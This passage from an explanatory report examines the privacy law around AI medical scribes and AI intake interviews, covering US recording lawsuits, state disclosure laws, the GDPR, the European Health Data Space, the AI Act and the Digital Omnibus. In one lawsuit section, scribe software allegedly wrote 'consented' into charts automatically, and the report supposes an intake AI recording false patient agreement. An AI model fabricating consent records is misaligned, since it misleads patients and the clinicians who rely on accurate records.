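The order binds only BetterHelp, but it gives other companies a good idea of what the FTC considers deceptive. Much depends on a company's own promises, so one that HIPAA doesn't cover and that has promised its customers less may be harder to accuse of deception.

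### Three lawsuits over recorded visits

The hospital lawsuits concern ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a medical visit and draft the doctor's notes. A scribe captures whatever patients say about their jobs, homes and families, though it doesn't question them, and it may send the recording to another company. All three hospital groups used a scribe from Abridge, a Pittsburgh company.

Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare in a San Diego court in November 2025. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports his claim that he discovered the recording when he read the notes from a July appointment. The notes stated that he had "consented", which he denies. He alleges that Abridge's software added such statements to charts automatically. According to the lawsuit, the clinic apologised and told him the recording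 could stay on Abridge's servers for about a month.

If Saucedo is right about the notes, a clinic that checked its records would have found evidence of consent even for visits where nobody had asked for it. An AI intake system could create the same false evidence if it wrote "patient agreed" in every summary, even for patients who closed the notice without reading it.

Saucedo's lawyers cite California's rule that everyone in a confidential conversation must agree to a recording. They also cite the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which they argue requires written authorisation before a provider shares identifiable medical information with an outside company. They estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. The state penal code allows damages of $5,000 per violation, according to Sisson, in *Does AI belong in the exam room?* One violation for each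 of 100,000 patients would come to:

100,000 × $5,000 = $500 million

A court may never allow a claim on behalf of that many people, but the figure explains why hospitals take these cases seriously. Sharp has declined to discuss the lawsuit. One possible defence is the medical-information law's exception for companies that process data for a provider, but it would not answer the separate claim about recording. The case was still open in spring 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.

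The suit against Allegheny Health Network, which has 14 hospitals, is newer. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026), published on 5 November, reports that the plaintiffs accuse healthcare providers of breaking Pennsylvania's wiretapping law by using AI. Like California, Pennsylvania generally requires everyone in a private conversation to agree to a recording, so proof that patients had agreed would be a strong defence.

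The network might also argue that the plaintiffs have not described their own conversations in enough detail. In February 2026 a federal judge gave that reason for dismissing a suit under the same law over a different Pennsylvania hospital group's website, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026). But another judge let a similar claim against Warren General Hospital continue, as Law360's *Pa. Hospital Must Face Bulk Of Website Pixel Tracking Row* reports.

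Allegheny's parent company, Highmark Health, also owns an insurer. Abridge (2025) announced plans with Highmark that included a tool for prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The tool would work during the conversation between doctor and patient. The announcement does not state that the insurer would receive recordings, but a patient who agreed to let software help with the doctor's notes might not expect the same conversation to support an insurance decision.

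In the third case, a mother using the name Jane Doe sued Dayton Children's Hospital in federal court in Ohio. She alleges that nobody told her or her children that Abridge's tool was recording their visits, according to WHIO's *Dayton Children's Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026). The children's care included mental-health services. Van Alstin (2026) reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that Doe also alleges the recordings went to Abridge's servers and the company used them to improve its products.

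Doe's main claims are a lack of informed consent and a failure to disclose that Abridge received the conversations. Doe wants damages and an order to stop the hospital from using the tool. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its technology is secure and complies with HIPAA. The case had just begun when WHIO reported it on 27 November 2026.

It is unclear how many visits the Dayton case might cover. Doe alleges that the hospital had adopted the tool in all its clinics by May 2025, but according to a local report from around that time, about 25% of clinicians were using it. Both could be true if every clinic had the tool but only some clinicians had started using it.

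### Why recording law can require more than HIPAA

HIPAA mainly regulates what a provider does with patient information, whereas recording laws regulate how someone captures a conversation. HIPAA also leaves stricter state privacy laws in force. A hospital could have a proper contract with Abridge, encrypt every recording and use it only for treatment, yet still break California law because the doctor didn't ask the patient for consent to record.

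Plaintiffs used both kinds of law in a case against two other Californian health systems. In their *Class Complaint* (2026), Christina Washington, Dennis Gueretta and Rebecca Matulic sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare for invasion of privacy and under the Federal Wiretap Act and California's recording, medical-information and unfair-competition laws. Alston Privacy notes in a commentary that the complaint focuses on the recording itself and not only on what happened to the data. Deleting a recording after a month would therefore not undo the alleged violation.

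The Federal Wiretap Act is less strict than California's law because it generally allows a recording if one participant agrees. Ohio has a similar rule. A doctor in Dayton, as a participant in the conversation, could agree to the recording without telling the family, which may be a serious obstacle to any claim that the recording alone was illegal. Under the federal law, however, one participant's consent is not enough if the recording is made to commit a crime or another legal wrong. Plaintiffs in hospital cases often argue that disclosing patient information to an outside company was such a wrong.

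Even where patients must agree, they may learn little from a short verbal request. Abridge suggests that doctors say a tool records the conversation to help write the notes, then ask whether the patient is happy with that. A patient who says yes has agreed to a recording, but has not learned that it will go to another company or how long that company will keep it. Saucedo alleges that nobody asked him at all, so his case may not settle whether this wording is enough.

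Other hospitals in San Diego described stricter procedures to Sisson. UC San Diego Health asks for written consent once a year and verbal consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Asking everyone matters because a recording can include a spouse's medical history or a parent's job.

Patients may also be unable to check what a recording contains. A trial court in Washington state ruled that Gail Raphael had no right to the AI recording of her telehealth visit, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. State law gives patients access to their health information but exempts material compiled solely for purposes such as quality assurance or administration. An intake transcript that a doctor uses for diagnosis would be harder to exempt. A clinic might still refuse to release the interview audio if it used only the written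 summary for care.

### Whether recording law covers an intake interview

A claim of secret recording would be weaker for a typed intake interview than for a visit. A patient in an examination room may reasonably think that only the doctor is listening, while someone who types answers into an intake system knows that the software receives them and probably expects the clinic to save them. The claim would be weaker still if the page explains that the doctor will read the transcript.

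The stronger claim would be that an outsider was reading the messages. California law limits when third parties can read a communication in transit between two others, and courts have applied this to websites. A clinic can't eavesdrop on its own chat with a patient because it is a party to the chat, but its software vendor or the company that supplies the language model might count as a third party.

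Federal judges in California disagree about when a vendor counts as a third party. Some treat it as a tool of the business that hired it, like a tape recorder. Others consider whether it could use the conversation for its own purposes. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a judge took the second approach and let customers pursue claims over Google software that allegedly listened to their calls with other companies. On that view, an intake vendor able to train a model on a patient's answers could count as a third party even if it never did so.

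Several cases have involved typed information. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a man entered details including his medical history on an insurance website before he clicked to accept its privacy policy. A federal appeals court held that California's wiretapping law requires consent before the recording, so agreeing afterwards was not enough. An AI intake system that shows its privacy notice only when the patient submits the finished interview could have the same problem.

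Horvitz & Levy's *Doe v. Adventist Health System/West* (2026) describes a case, which reached a California appeals court in July 2026, in which patients also brought recording and medical-privacy claims over an online health risk questionnaire. Law360's *Veradigm Can't Shake Suit Over Patient Portal Data Tracking* reports that a federal judge in Illinois refused to dismiss wiretap claims alleging that a health technology company passed patient-portal information to Google. In both cases, the alleged recipients included an advertising or analytics business. A vendor that only runs the clinic's intake software has a better argument that it is part of the clinic's service.

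A spoken interview is closer to the hospital cases. The patient knows that software is listening but may think it only converts speech to text and discards the sound. According to *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (Mealey's, 2026), a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that plaintiffs could proceed with claims about interception and the collection of voice data against Otter.ai, whose software transcribes online meetings. The judge dismissed some claims because certain plaintiffs had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy. Patients discussing their health would usually show that more easily than people in a business meeting.

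If the nurse answers aloud in her kitchen, her phone may also record her father-in-law describing his cough. She has agreed to the recording, but he may not know about it. An intake system can't see who else is in the kitchen, so it can't ask everyone present for consent as UC San Diego's staff can in an examination room. A clinic could reduce the risk by asking the patient to find a private place before starting, and by keeping the text and deleting the audio immediately. Neither step replaces the father-in-law's agreement in a state that requires it.

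### Disclosure laws and a proposed ban on data sales

Few states have laws specifically about AI transcription, so patients and regulators rely on older privacy laws (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, *AI Transcription Tools*, 2026). Many of the newer laws require providers to tell patients about the AI but not to get their consent.

Under a California law that took effect in January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health must state that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. In an online chat, the statement must stay visible throughout. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. An intake chat usually sends its questions without this review, so the clinic would probably have to disclose its use of AI when the questions concern the patient's health.

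A Texas law in force since January 2026 requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in a health service or treatment. They must do so by the day the service begins, except in an emergency, when they can do it afterwards. A patient in either state could know that an AI was asking the questions but not which company received the answers or how long it would keep them.

Illinois went further for therapy with a law passed in August 2025. Therapists must explain in writing how and why they will use AI, and get the client's consent, before using it to help with a session that they record or transcribe. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as consent. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental-health providers increasingly use AI to record conversations, which may increase the need for such rules.

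Federal lawmakers have proposed a bill to ban the sale of health and location data entered into AI systems, as *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* reported in June 2026 (Ofonagoro, 2026). Such a ban could protect people who use consumer chatbots not covered by HIPAA, whether or not they had read a privacy policy.

Its effect would depend heavily on how it defined "sale" and "health and location data". The FTC accused BetterHelp of giving data to advertising companies to improve its own marketing, not of selling lists for cash, so a narrow definition of "sale" would not cover that conduct. The nurse's fever and address would clearly count as health and location data, but her job and household size might not, although they help to identify her. A definition that covered everything a person tells a health chatbot would avoid arguments over whether each answer counts.

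### Agreeing to questions that nobody has written yet

Before an intake chat, a clinic can list the topics but not every question. A patient who agrees to discuss work may not expect to name a client or describe an unreported chemical spill. Patients who tick one box at the start therefore can't know much about what they are agreeing to reveal.

However, a patient can decide whether to answer each question when it appears. For that choice to be useful, the system needs to explain why it is asking and let the patient skip the question. "Some infections are common in particular countries. Have you travelled in the past month?" gives the nurse a reason to mention Nigeria. If she declines, the record should show that she did not answer, so her doctor can ask again.

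Patients can't judge later uses in the same way because they never see them happen. A clinic knows these uses in advance, even if it doesn't know which questions will be asked. It can therefore name the vendor and give patients the notice and separate choice about model training that Sorin and Klang recommend. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that consent to AI recording should be separate from other paperwork and that patients should be able to withdraw it.

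The clinic should explain the limits of withdrawing consent. The clinic can stop future sharing and tell a vendor to delete a recording, but it usually can't remove information that a doctor has already relied on, because it has to keep medical records. A vendor that has trained a model on de-identified transcripts may no longer be able to find the patient's words, let alone remove their influence on the model.

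Giving patients a real chance to refuse is harder than wording the notice. If the nurse can see a doctor tomorrow by completing the chat but must otherwise wait a week, she will probably agree whatever she thinks of the privacy terms. Participants in the Boston trial were assured that refusing would not affect their care. A clinic can give the same assurance only if it has another way to ask the questions.

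That alternative need not cost much. Suppose a clinic sees 100 patients a day, 5 refuse the chat, and a member of staff needs 10 minutes to interview each of them:

5 × 10 = 50 minutes of staff time a day

The cost would rise if many more people refused, but the clinic would also learn from a high refusal rate that its patients didn't trust the system. The interview with staff would let patients avoid the software vendor and the company behind the language model without losing their appointment, though their answers would still go into the medical record.

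Some uses of patient data are unsuitable for a consent form, even when patients have a good alternative. A sick person who wants an appointment is in a poor position to bargain over advertising and has little to gain from it. The FTC's order banned BetterHelp outright from using health information for advertising, so its customers do not have to make that choice. A clinic could include the same ban in its contract with an intake vendor, so patients would have one fewer permission to consider while ill.

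## European data-protection law applied to an intake interview

A clinic in the European Union has to justify asking a question as well as using the answer, because the GDPR applies as soon as an AI intake system collects a patient's words. The clinic therefore needs a reason to ask someone with a sprained ankle about a recent holiday, even if only the doctor will read the reply. HIPAA's minimum necessary rule, by contrast, doesn't limit what a clinic asks its own patients.

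### Rules that shape the interview

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the main principles, and Article 25 requires organisations to build them into their systems. The table applies these principles to the nurse who had a fever after visiting her mother in Nigeria.

| Rule | What it requires | The nurse's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | Collect data for a stated purpose, and don't use it for an incompatible one | The clinic may use the trip to diagnose her fever, but not to sell her travel insurance |
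| Data minimisation | Collect only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose | The doctor needs the country and dates, but not her mother's name |
| Storage limitation | Keep data that identifies people no longer than the purpose requires | The doctor's note may stay for years, but the clinic can delete the raw chat much sooner |
| Transparency | Tell people in plain language what happens to their data | Before the chat, she learns who will receive her answers and how long they will keep them |
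| Protection by design and by default | Build these limits into the software and its initial settings | Billing staff cannot see the trip unless a claim depends on it |

Data minimisation requires data to be adequate as well as limited to what is necessary. An interview too short to support a safe diagnosis would therefore break the same rule as one that includes unnecessary personal questions.

Purpose limitation allows a clinic to use data for new purposes that are compatible with the original one. To decide whether a use is compatible, the clinic considers how closely it relates to the original purpose, what the patient would expect, how sensitive the data is, what harm could follow and what safeguards exist. Reading a sample of transcripts to find pointless questions would probably be compatible, but telling the nurse's employer about her trip would not. The GDPR treats scientific research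 as compatible if the researchers apply suitable safeguards, though they still need a lawful ground for using health data.

National record-keeping laws complicate the storage rule. German doctors, for example, must keep treatment records for ten years after treatment ends. An irrelevant answer that reaches the record may therefore stay there for a decade, so it is better to remove it before the doctor files the summary.

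### Why care usually does not rest on consent

A clinic needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR for any use of personal data. Health data is special-category data, so the clinic also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9 to use it. A public hospital can usually rely on its public task as the legal basis, and a private clinic on its contract with the patient. Both can usually rely on the exception in Article 9(2)(h), which covers medical diagnosis and treatment. This exception applies only if the data is handled by, or under the responsibility of, someone with a legal duty of secrecy.

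Consent would be a poor legal basis for recording these details. Under the GDPR, a person must be free to refuse consent and able to withdraw it at any time. A sick patient who must tick a box to see a doctor isn't free to refuse, and a doctor can't delete the reasons for a prescription because the patient withdraws consent. Consent to an examination or operation is a separate matter under medical law.

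A clinic normally needs explicit consent to give identifiable answers to an advertiser. Explicit consent is usually also needed if the software vendor wants to train its own model on those answers, unless a national research law permits this on other grounds. A vendor that only runs interviews on the clinic's instructions can rely on the clinic's legal grounds. If it trains its own product, it has chosen its own purpose for the data, so it needs its own legal basis and exception. National law may also require consent for particular steps, such as recording a patient's voice.

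A single "I agree" button wrongly suggests that patients can refuse data uses that are part of their care, and it is too vague to count as consent to optional uses.

### When a job or an address becomes special-category data

The special categories of personal data include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Jobs and addresses are not listed, but they can qualify because of their context or what they imply. For example, the job title "nurse" is ordinary personal data in a staff directory, but it is part of a record about the person's health in an intake transcript that also mentions their fever.

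In August 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing the name of a person's spouse or partner could indirectly reveal that person's sexual orientation and therefore involved special-category data. Lithuania required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and its ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, which could include such names. A man who answers "my husband" when an AI intake system asks who lives with him also reveals his sexual orientation.

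In case C-21/23, a competitor sued a German pharmacist who had used Amazon to sell non-prescription medicines that only pharmacies could sell. In October 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that a customer's name, delivery address and order details were health data even if the medicine was only probably for that customer.

These rulings make less difference in a clinic, because the patient's symptoms already require an exception. They matter more if a vendor deletes the symptoms, keeps a table of patients' jobs, addresses and journeys, and treats the table as ordinary data. An address in that table still shows that the person sought care, and a visit to a mother in Nigeria suggests ethnic origin. Leaving all the answers in one transcript doesn't help the vendor either, because the Court held in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data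 together and can't separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set.

Taken literally, this reasoning could make almost any address sensitive data, because neighbourhoods differ in wealth, religion and ethnic make-up. The rulings set no minimum probability for an inference. A clinic can avoid much of the argument by protecting the whole social history as carefully as it protects the symptoms.

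### Coded transcripts

Before sharing transcripts, a clinic may replace patients' names with codes and keep the list that matches codes to names. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation. The transcripts remain personal data for the clinic because it can still look up any patient. Case C-413/23 P addressed whether pseudonymised data are also personal data for the recipient.

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to them. Some of the shareholders and creditors complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte.

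The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that coded data may not be personal data for a recipient if the coding effectively prevents that recipient from identifying people. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU bodies, but that regulation defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

The Court of Justice of the EU held that an organisation's duty to inform people begins when it collects their data and depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them. A clinic that plans to send coded transcripts to a vendor must therefore tell patients beforehand, even if the vendor could never identify them. The organisation that shares the data remains bound by data-protection law (Data Protection Report, 2025).

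A vendor would struggle to argue that coded intake transcripts are not personal data in its hands if they describe jobs, journeys and households in detail. The test is whether someone could identify the patients by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and technology available. Li identified some scientists from their interviews quickly and cheaply. Most patients are harder to find online, but the vendor would need to show that this was true of its own patients. It would have a much better case if it held only a table with "cough" and "flour dust at work".

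### A patient with a cough and a patient with a sprained ankle

Suppose one patient completes an AI intake interview about a two-week cough and another about a twisted ankle. The cough could be tuberculosis, whooping cough or a reaction to something at work, so the patient's circumstances may affect the diagnosis. The ankle is a simpler problem, and most of the useful questions about it concern recovery.

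The tables give one defensible set of answers, and a clinic's doctors might decide some of them differently. "With the record" means for as long as national law requires the clinic to keep medical notes.

**Two-week cough**

| Topic | Does the doctor need it? | How precisely? | Who should see it? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Yes | Type and length of exposure, such as "flour dust for ten years" | Doctor | With the record |
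| Residence | Partly | "Damp bedroom" or "shared hostel" | Doctor; reception staff see only the postal address | Conditions with the record; old addresses until the clinic no longer needs them |
| Travel | Yes | Country and dates | Doctor, and health officials if the illness is reportable | With the record if it affects care; otherwise delete after the visit |
| Household | Yes | "Baby under one" or "another adult coughing" | Doctor | With the record |

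**Sprained ankle**

| Topic | Does the doctor need it? | How precisely? | Who should see it? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Sometimes | "On my feet all day" | Doctor writing a sick note | With the note |
| Residence | Only if walking is difficult | "Stairs to the front door" | Staff arranging crutches or help | Until recovery, unless it becomes part of the record |
| Travel | Usually not | Nothing | Nobody | Not collected |
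| Household | Only if the patient needs help | "Someone can help: yes or no" | Staff arranging help | Until recovery, unless it becomes part of the record |

Some cases need more detail. If the doctor suspects Legionnaires' disease, which people can catch from a building's water system, the name of a hotel may help officials find the source. If the patient twisted the ankle at work, an accident insurer may need the employer's name. The system or a member of staff can ask for these details once there is a reason to.

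The employer shows how much a coarser answer can protect. Suppose the patient with the cough works at a bakery with eight staff, in a town of 80,000 people. The bakery's name alone narrows the record to eight people. If one resident in 400 works with flour dust, recording the exposure instead leaves:

80,000 × 1/400 = 200

The doctor still learns what might be irritating the patient's lungs. But the other answers soon narrow the group again. If one resident in 50 recently visited the same country and one in 40 lives with a baby, and these details are independent, the expected number of matches falls to:

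200 × 1/50 × 1/40 = 0.1

Coarser answers make the record less revealing but not anonymous. The clinic still has to control who sees it and decide what to do with details that patients volunteer. A patient who is asked only about dust may reply with the name of the bakery where they work and a complaint about its owner. The system could convert the reply to "flour dust", show the patient that version to check, and delete the rest.

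### The risk of asking too little

Doctors may object that nobody knows which details matter until the diagnosis is clear. Suppose the second patient doesn't remember twisting the ankle but assumes it is sprained because it is swollen. The patient has just taken an eleven-hour flight, and the swelling comes from a blood clot in the leg. A system that drops the travel question once the patient reports a sprained ankle could miss a dangerous illness. The physician in Dallas also thought travel was unimportant for Duncan's symptoms.

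The GDPR doesn't require a clinic to take that risk. The system can first ask what happened, then ask further questions if the answers don't fit a simple sprain. For example, it would ask about recent long flights if the patient reported a swollen calf, or swelling without an injury. If 1,000 people a year reported a sprained ankle and 50 of them had one of these warning signs, the clinic could ask only those 50 and avoid recording the journeys of the other 950.

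This works only if the triggers are broad enough. A patient may have both a sprain and a clot, or may misremember an injury. Doctors should choose the triggers, and the clinic should check whether they lead to missed diagnoses or unnecessary questions. The system should always ask about travel for symptoms such as fever, where overlooking a recent journey can be fatal. An open question such as "Is there anything at work or at home that might have caused this?" would also give the patient a chance to mention something the rules don't cover.

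During an outbreak, a clinic may need to ask everyone about travel, including a patient who came in about an ankle, to protect other people in the waiting room. That is a different purpose and needs less detail. A yes or no to a list of affected places would be enough, and the clinic can delete a "no" soon after the visit.

### Relatives who never took part

A patient with a cough may describe a partner's illness or a baby's vaccinations. If those people are identifiable, the information is their personal data as well as the patient's. The Court of Justice dealt with this kind of disclosure in 2003, in the case of Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a website. She mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons, and the Court treated that remark as health data.

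A patient who talks about family members doesn't break the GDPR, because the regulation exempts purely personal and household activities. The exemption doesn't cover the clinic that records the conversation. The exception for medical diagnosis can cover facts about relatives that help to treat the patient, so the clinic doesn't need a partner's consent to record that the partner has a cough, but it would have trouble justifying recording the partner's employer.

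Under the GDPR, an organisation that gets someone's data from another person must normally tell the person the data is about within a month. One exception covers information that the organisation must keep secret under professional rules. This exception makes sense for a clinic, because writing to a patient's partner would disclose that the patient had sought care. The GDPR also doesn't require an organisation to collect extra details only to identify someone and comply with the law. A clinic that has recorded "partner, coughing" needn't ask for the partner's name and address to send a notice.

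Relatives can still ask the clinic to give them a copy of data about themselves or to correct it. The clinic must then protect the patient's confidentiality, and may have to refuse part of the request. A woman might reasonably want to know whether her husband's record describes her as violent or mentally ill. He might have told the doctor this in confidence, and revealing it could put him in danger. The clinic will face this conflict less often if it records less about relatives, but a doctor can't leave out a threat to a patient's safety to avoid a difficult request.

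### The impact assessment

Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting work that is likely to create a high risk to people, which specifically includes large-scale use of special-category data. A hospital that sends an AI interview to all its patients would almost certainly need one. A doctor working alone may not use data on a large scale, but the new technology and some patients' vulnerability could still make an assessment necessary.

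In the assessment, the organisation must describe the system, explain why the data is necessary, identify the risks to people and set out how it will reduce them. The tables for the cough and the ankle could form part of the assessment for an AI intake system. The clinic would write a similar row for each topic and common complaint, with a named doctor responsible for the medical reason. A vendor can supply technical information, but the clinic is responsible for the assessment.

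Because a language model can add questions of its own, the clinic also has to test how the system behaves. It could run 200 invented patients through the interview and count the questions outside the approved topics. If 14 of the 200 patients with minor injuries were asked about their employer or relatives without a reason, the rate would be:

14 ÷ 200 = 7%

The clinic could then change the instructions and repeat the test. It should test again when the vendor changes the model, because the earlier result may no longer apply. Where appropriate, the clinic must also seek the views of patients, who may notice risks that staff do not, such as a shared phone or a relative who fills in the answers. If a high risk remains, the clinic has to consult the data-protection authority before it begins.

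### Reuse under the European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU system for sharing health records between countries and making them available for research. The regulation that created it came into force in March 2025, but most of the rules on secondary uses, such as research, apply only from March 2029. From then on, researchers and other users can apply to a national body for access to records held by hospitals and clinics. Private clinics with fewer than ten staff are generally exempt from supplying records.

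Besides diagnoses and test results, the regulation covers social, economic, environmental and behavioural factors that affect health, so researchers could request occupation and housing details from an intake interview. They could use the data to study disease or train AI systems. They would normally receive anonymous data, or coded data if they can justify it, and would have to work with coded data inside a secure computer system.

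Patients don't have to consent to this reuse, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason and reverse that choice later. Opting out doesn't stop projects that already have a permit. Countries can also allow some public-interest uses of data from patients who have opted out, under strict conditions. An intake notice should explain these limits so that patients don't assume opting out removes their data from all research.

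The regulation forbids using the data for advertising or for decisions that harm people, including decisions about jobs or insurance that disadvantage them. On its face, that would prevent an immigration agency from using the research system to find people's addresses, as ICE did with Medicaid data. It wouldn't stop the agency from asking a clinic for records under another law.

A relative's position is less clear. The accountant's wife could opt out for her own medical record, but her headaches also appear in her husband's. If his record identifies her only as "wife", the system has no practical way to apply her choice to it. Her privacy would then depend on whether he opted out and on how well the data had been anonymised.

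### Emergency triage under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places additional duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those used to decide which emergency patients need care first. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives examples of what belongs in each class.

Draft EU guidelines treat software that ranks patients in an emergency department as high-risk even if it makes no clinical assessment, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). A chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental-health crisis could also qualify, while tools for managing medical appointments do not. An AI intake system that only collects answers before a routine visit would therefore probably not be high-risk, but it would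 be if a hospital used it to decide which patients to see first.

Under the draft, a whole system is high-risk if one of its modules has a high-risk purpose, so a vendor can't avoid the rules by calling triage a small extra feature. Arthur Cox explains that human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems and doesn't change their classification, so a system stays high-risk even if a nurse approves each ranking. A clinic that buys a routine intake tool and then uses it for emergencies might also take on the developer's duties, because it has changed the tool's purpose.

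Software that suggests diagnoses may also be a medical device. Under the AI Act, most AI-based medical devices that need an outside body's assessment are high-risk, whether or not they handle emergencies. Osborne Clarke notes that a triage tool that is also a medical device must comply with both the AI Act and the medical-device rules.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI embedded in regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. The GDPR already applies, so a hospital can't wait until 2027 to decide whether its triage chatbot needs patients' addresses.

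### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The most important proposed change for intake data was to the definition of personal data. Jones Day (2025) describes a more "relative" definition, under which information would count as personal only for a holder able to identify the person. A vendor with coded transcripts could then have argued more easily that the GDPR didn't apply to it.

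The Digital Omnibus's proposed change to the definition of personal data had some basis in Case C-413/23 P. But White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". EU governments had already removed the change from a draft early in 2026. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), along with the removal of changes to the rules on automated decisions.

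On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position. It would keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the position would also let companies train AI on personal data on the basis of their "legitimate interest", though people could object. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though Germany's objections included the website cookie rules and the lack of an advance study of the effects.

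Legitimate interest is only a legal basis, so a company relying on it would still need an exception to use health data. The Council's position would permit some use of sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards. The Commission's original proposal was aimed at sensitive data that remained in a training set even though the developer didn't need it. If the final law keeps that limit, the exception would be a weak justification for training on intake transcripts, because health information is their main content. A broader exception could let vendors train on patients' answers without asking them, and patients would have to know about the training to object.

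The proposal would also simplify impact assessments, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. None of this is law yet. Parliament must agree its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and Rudl reported that it planned to do so in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December 2026 that disagreements within the EPP, Parliament's largest group, had paused the talks.
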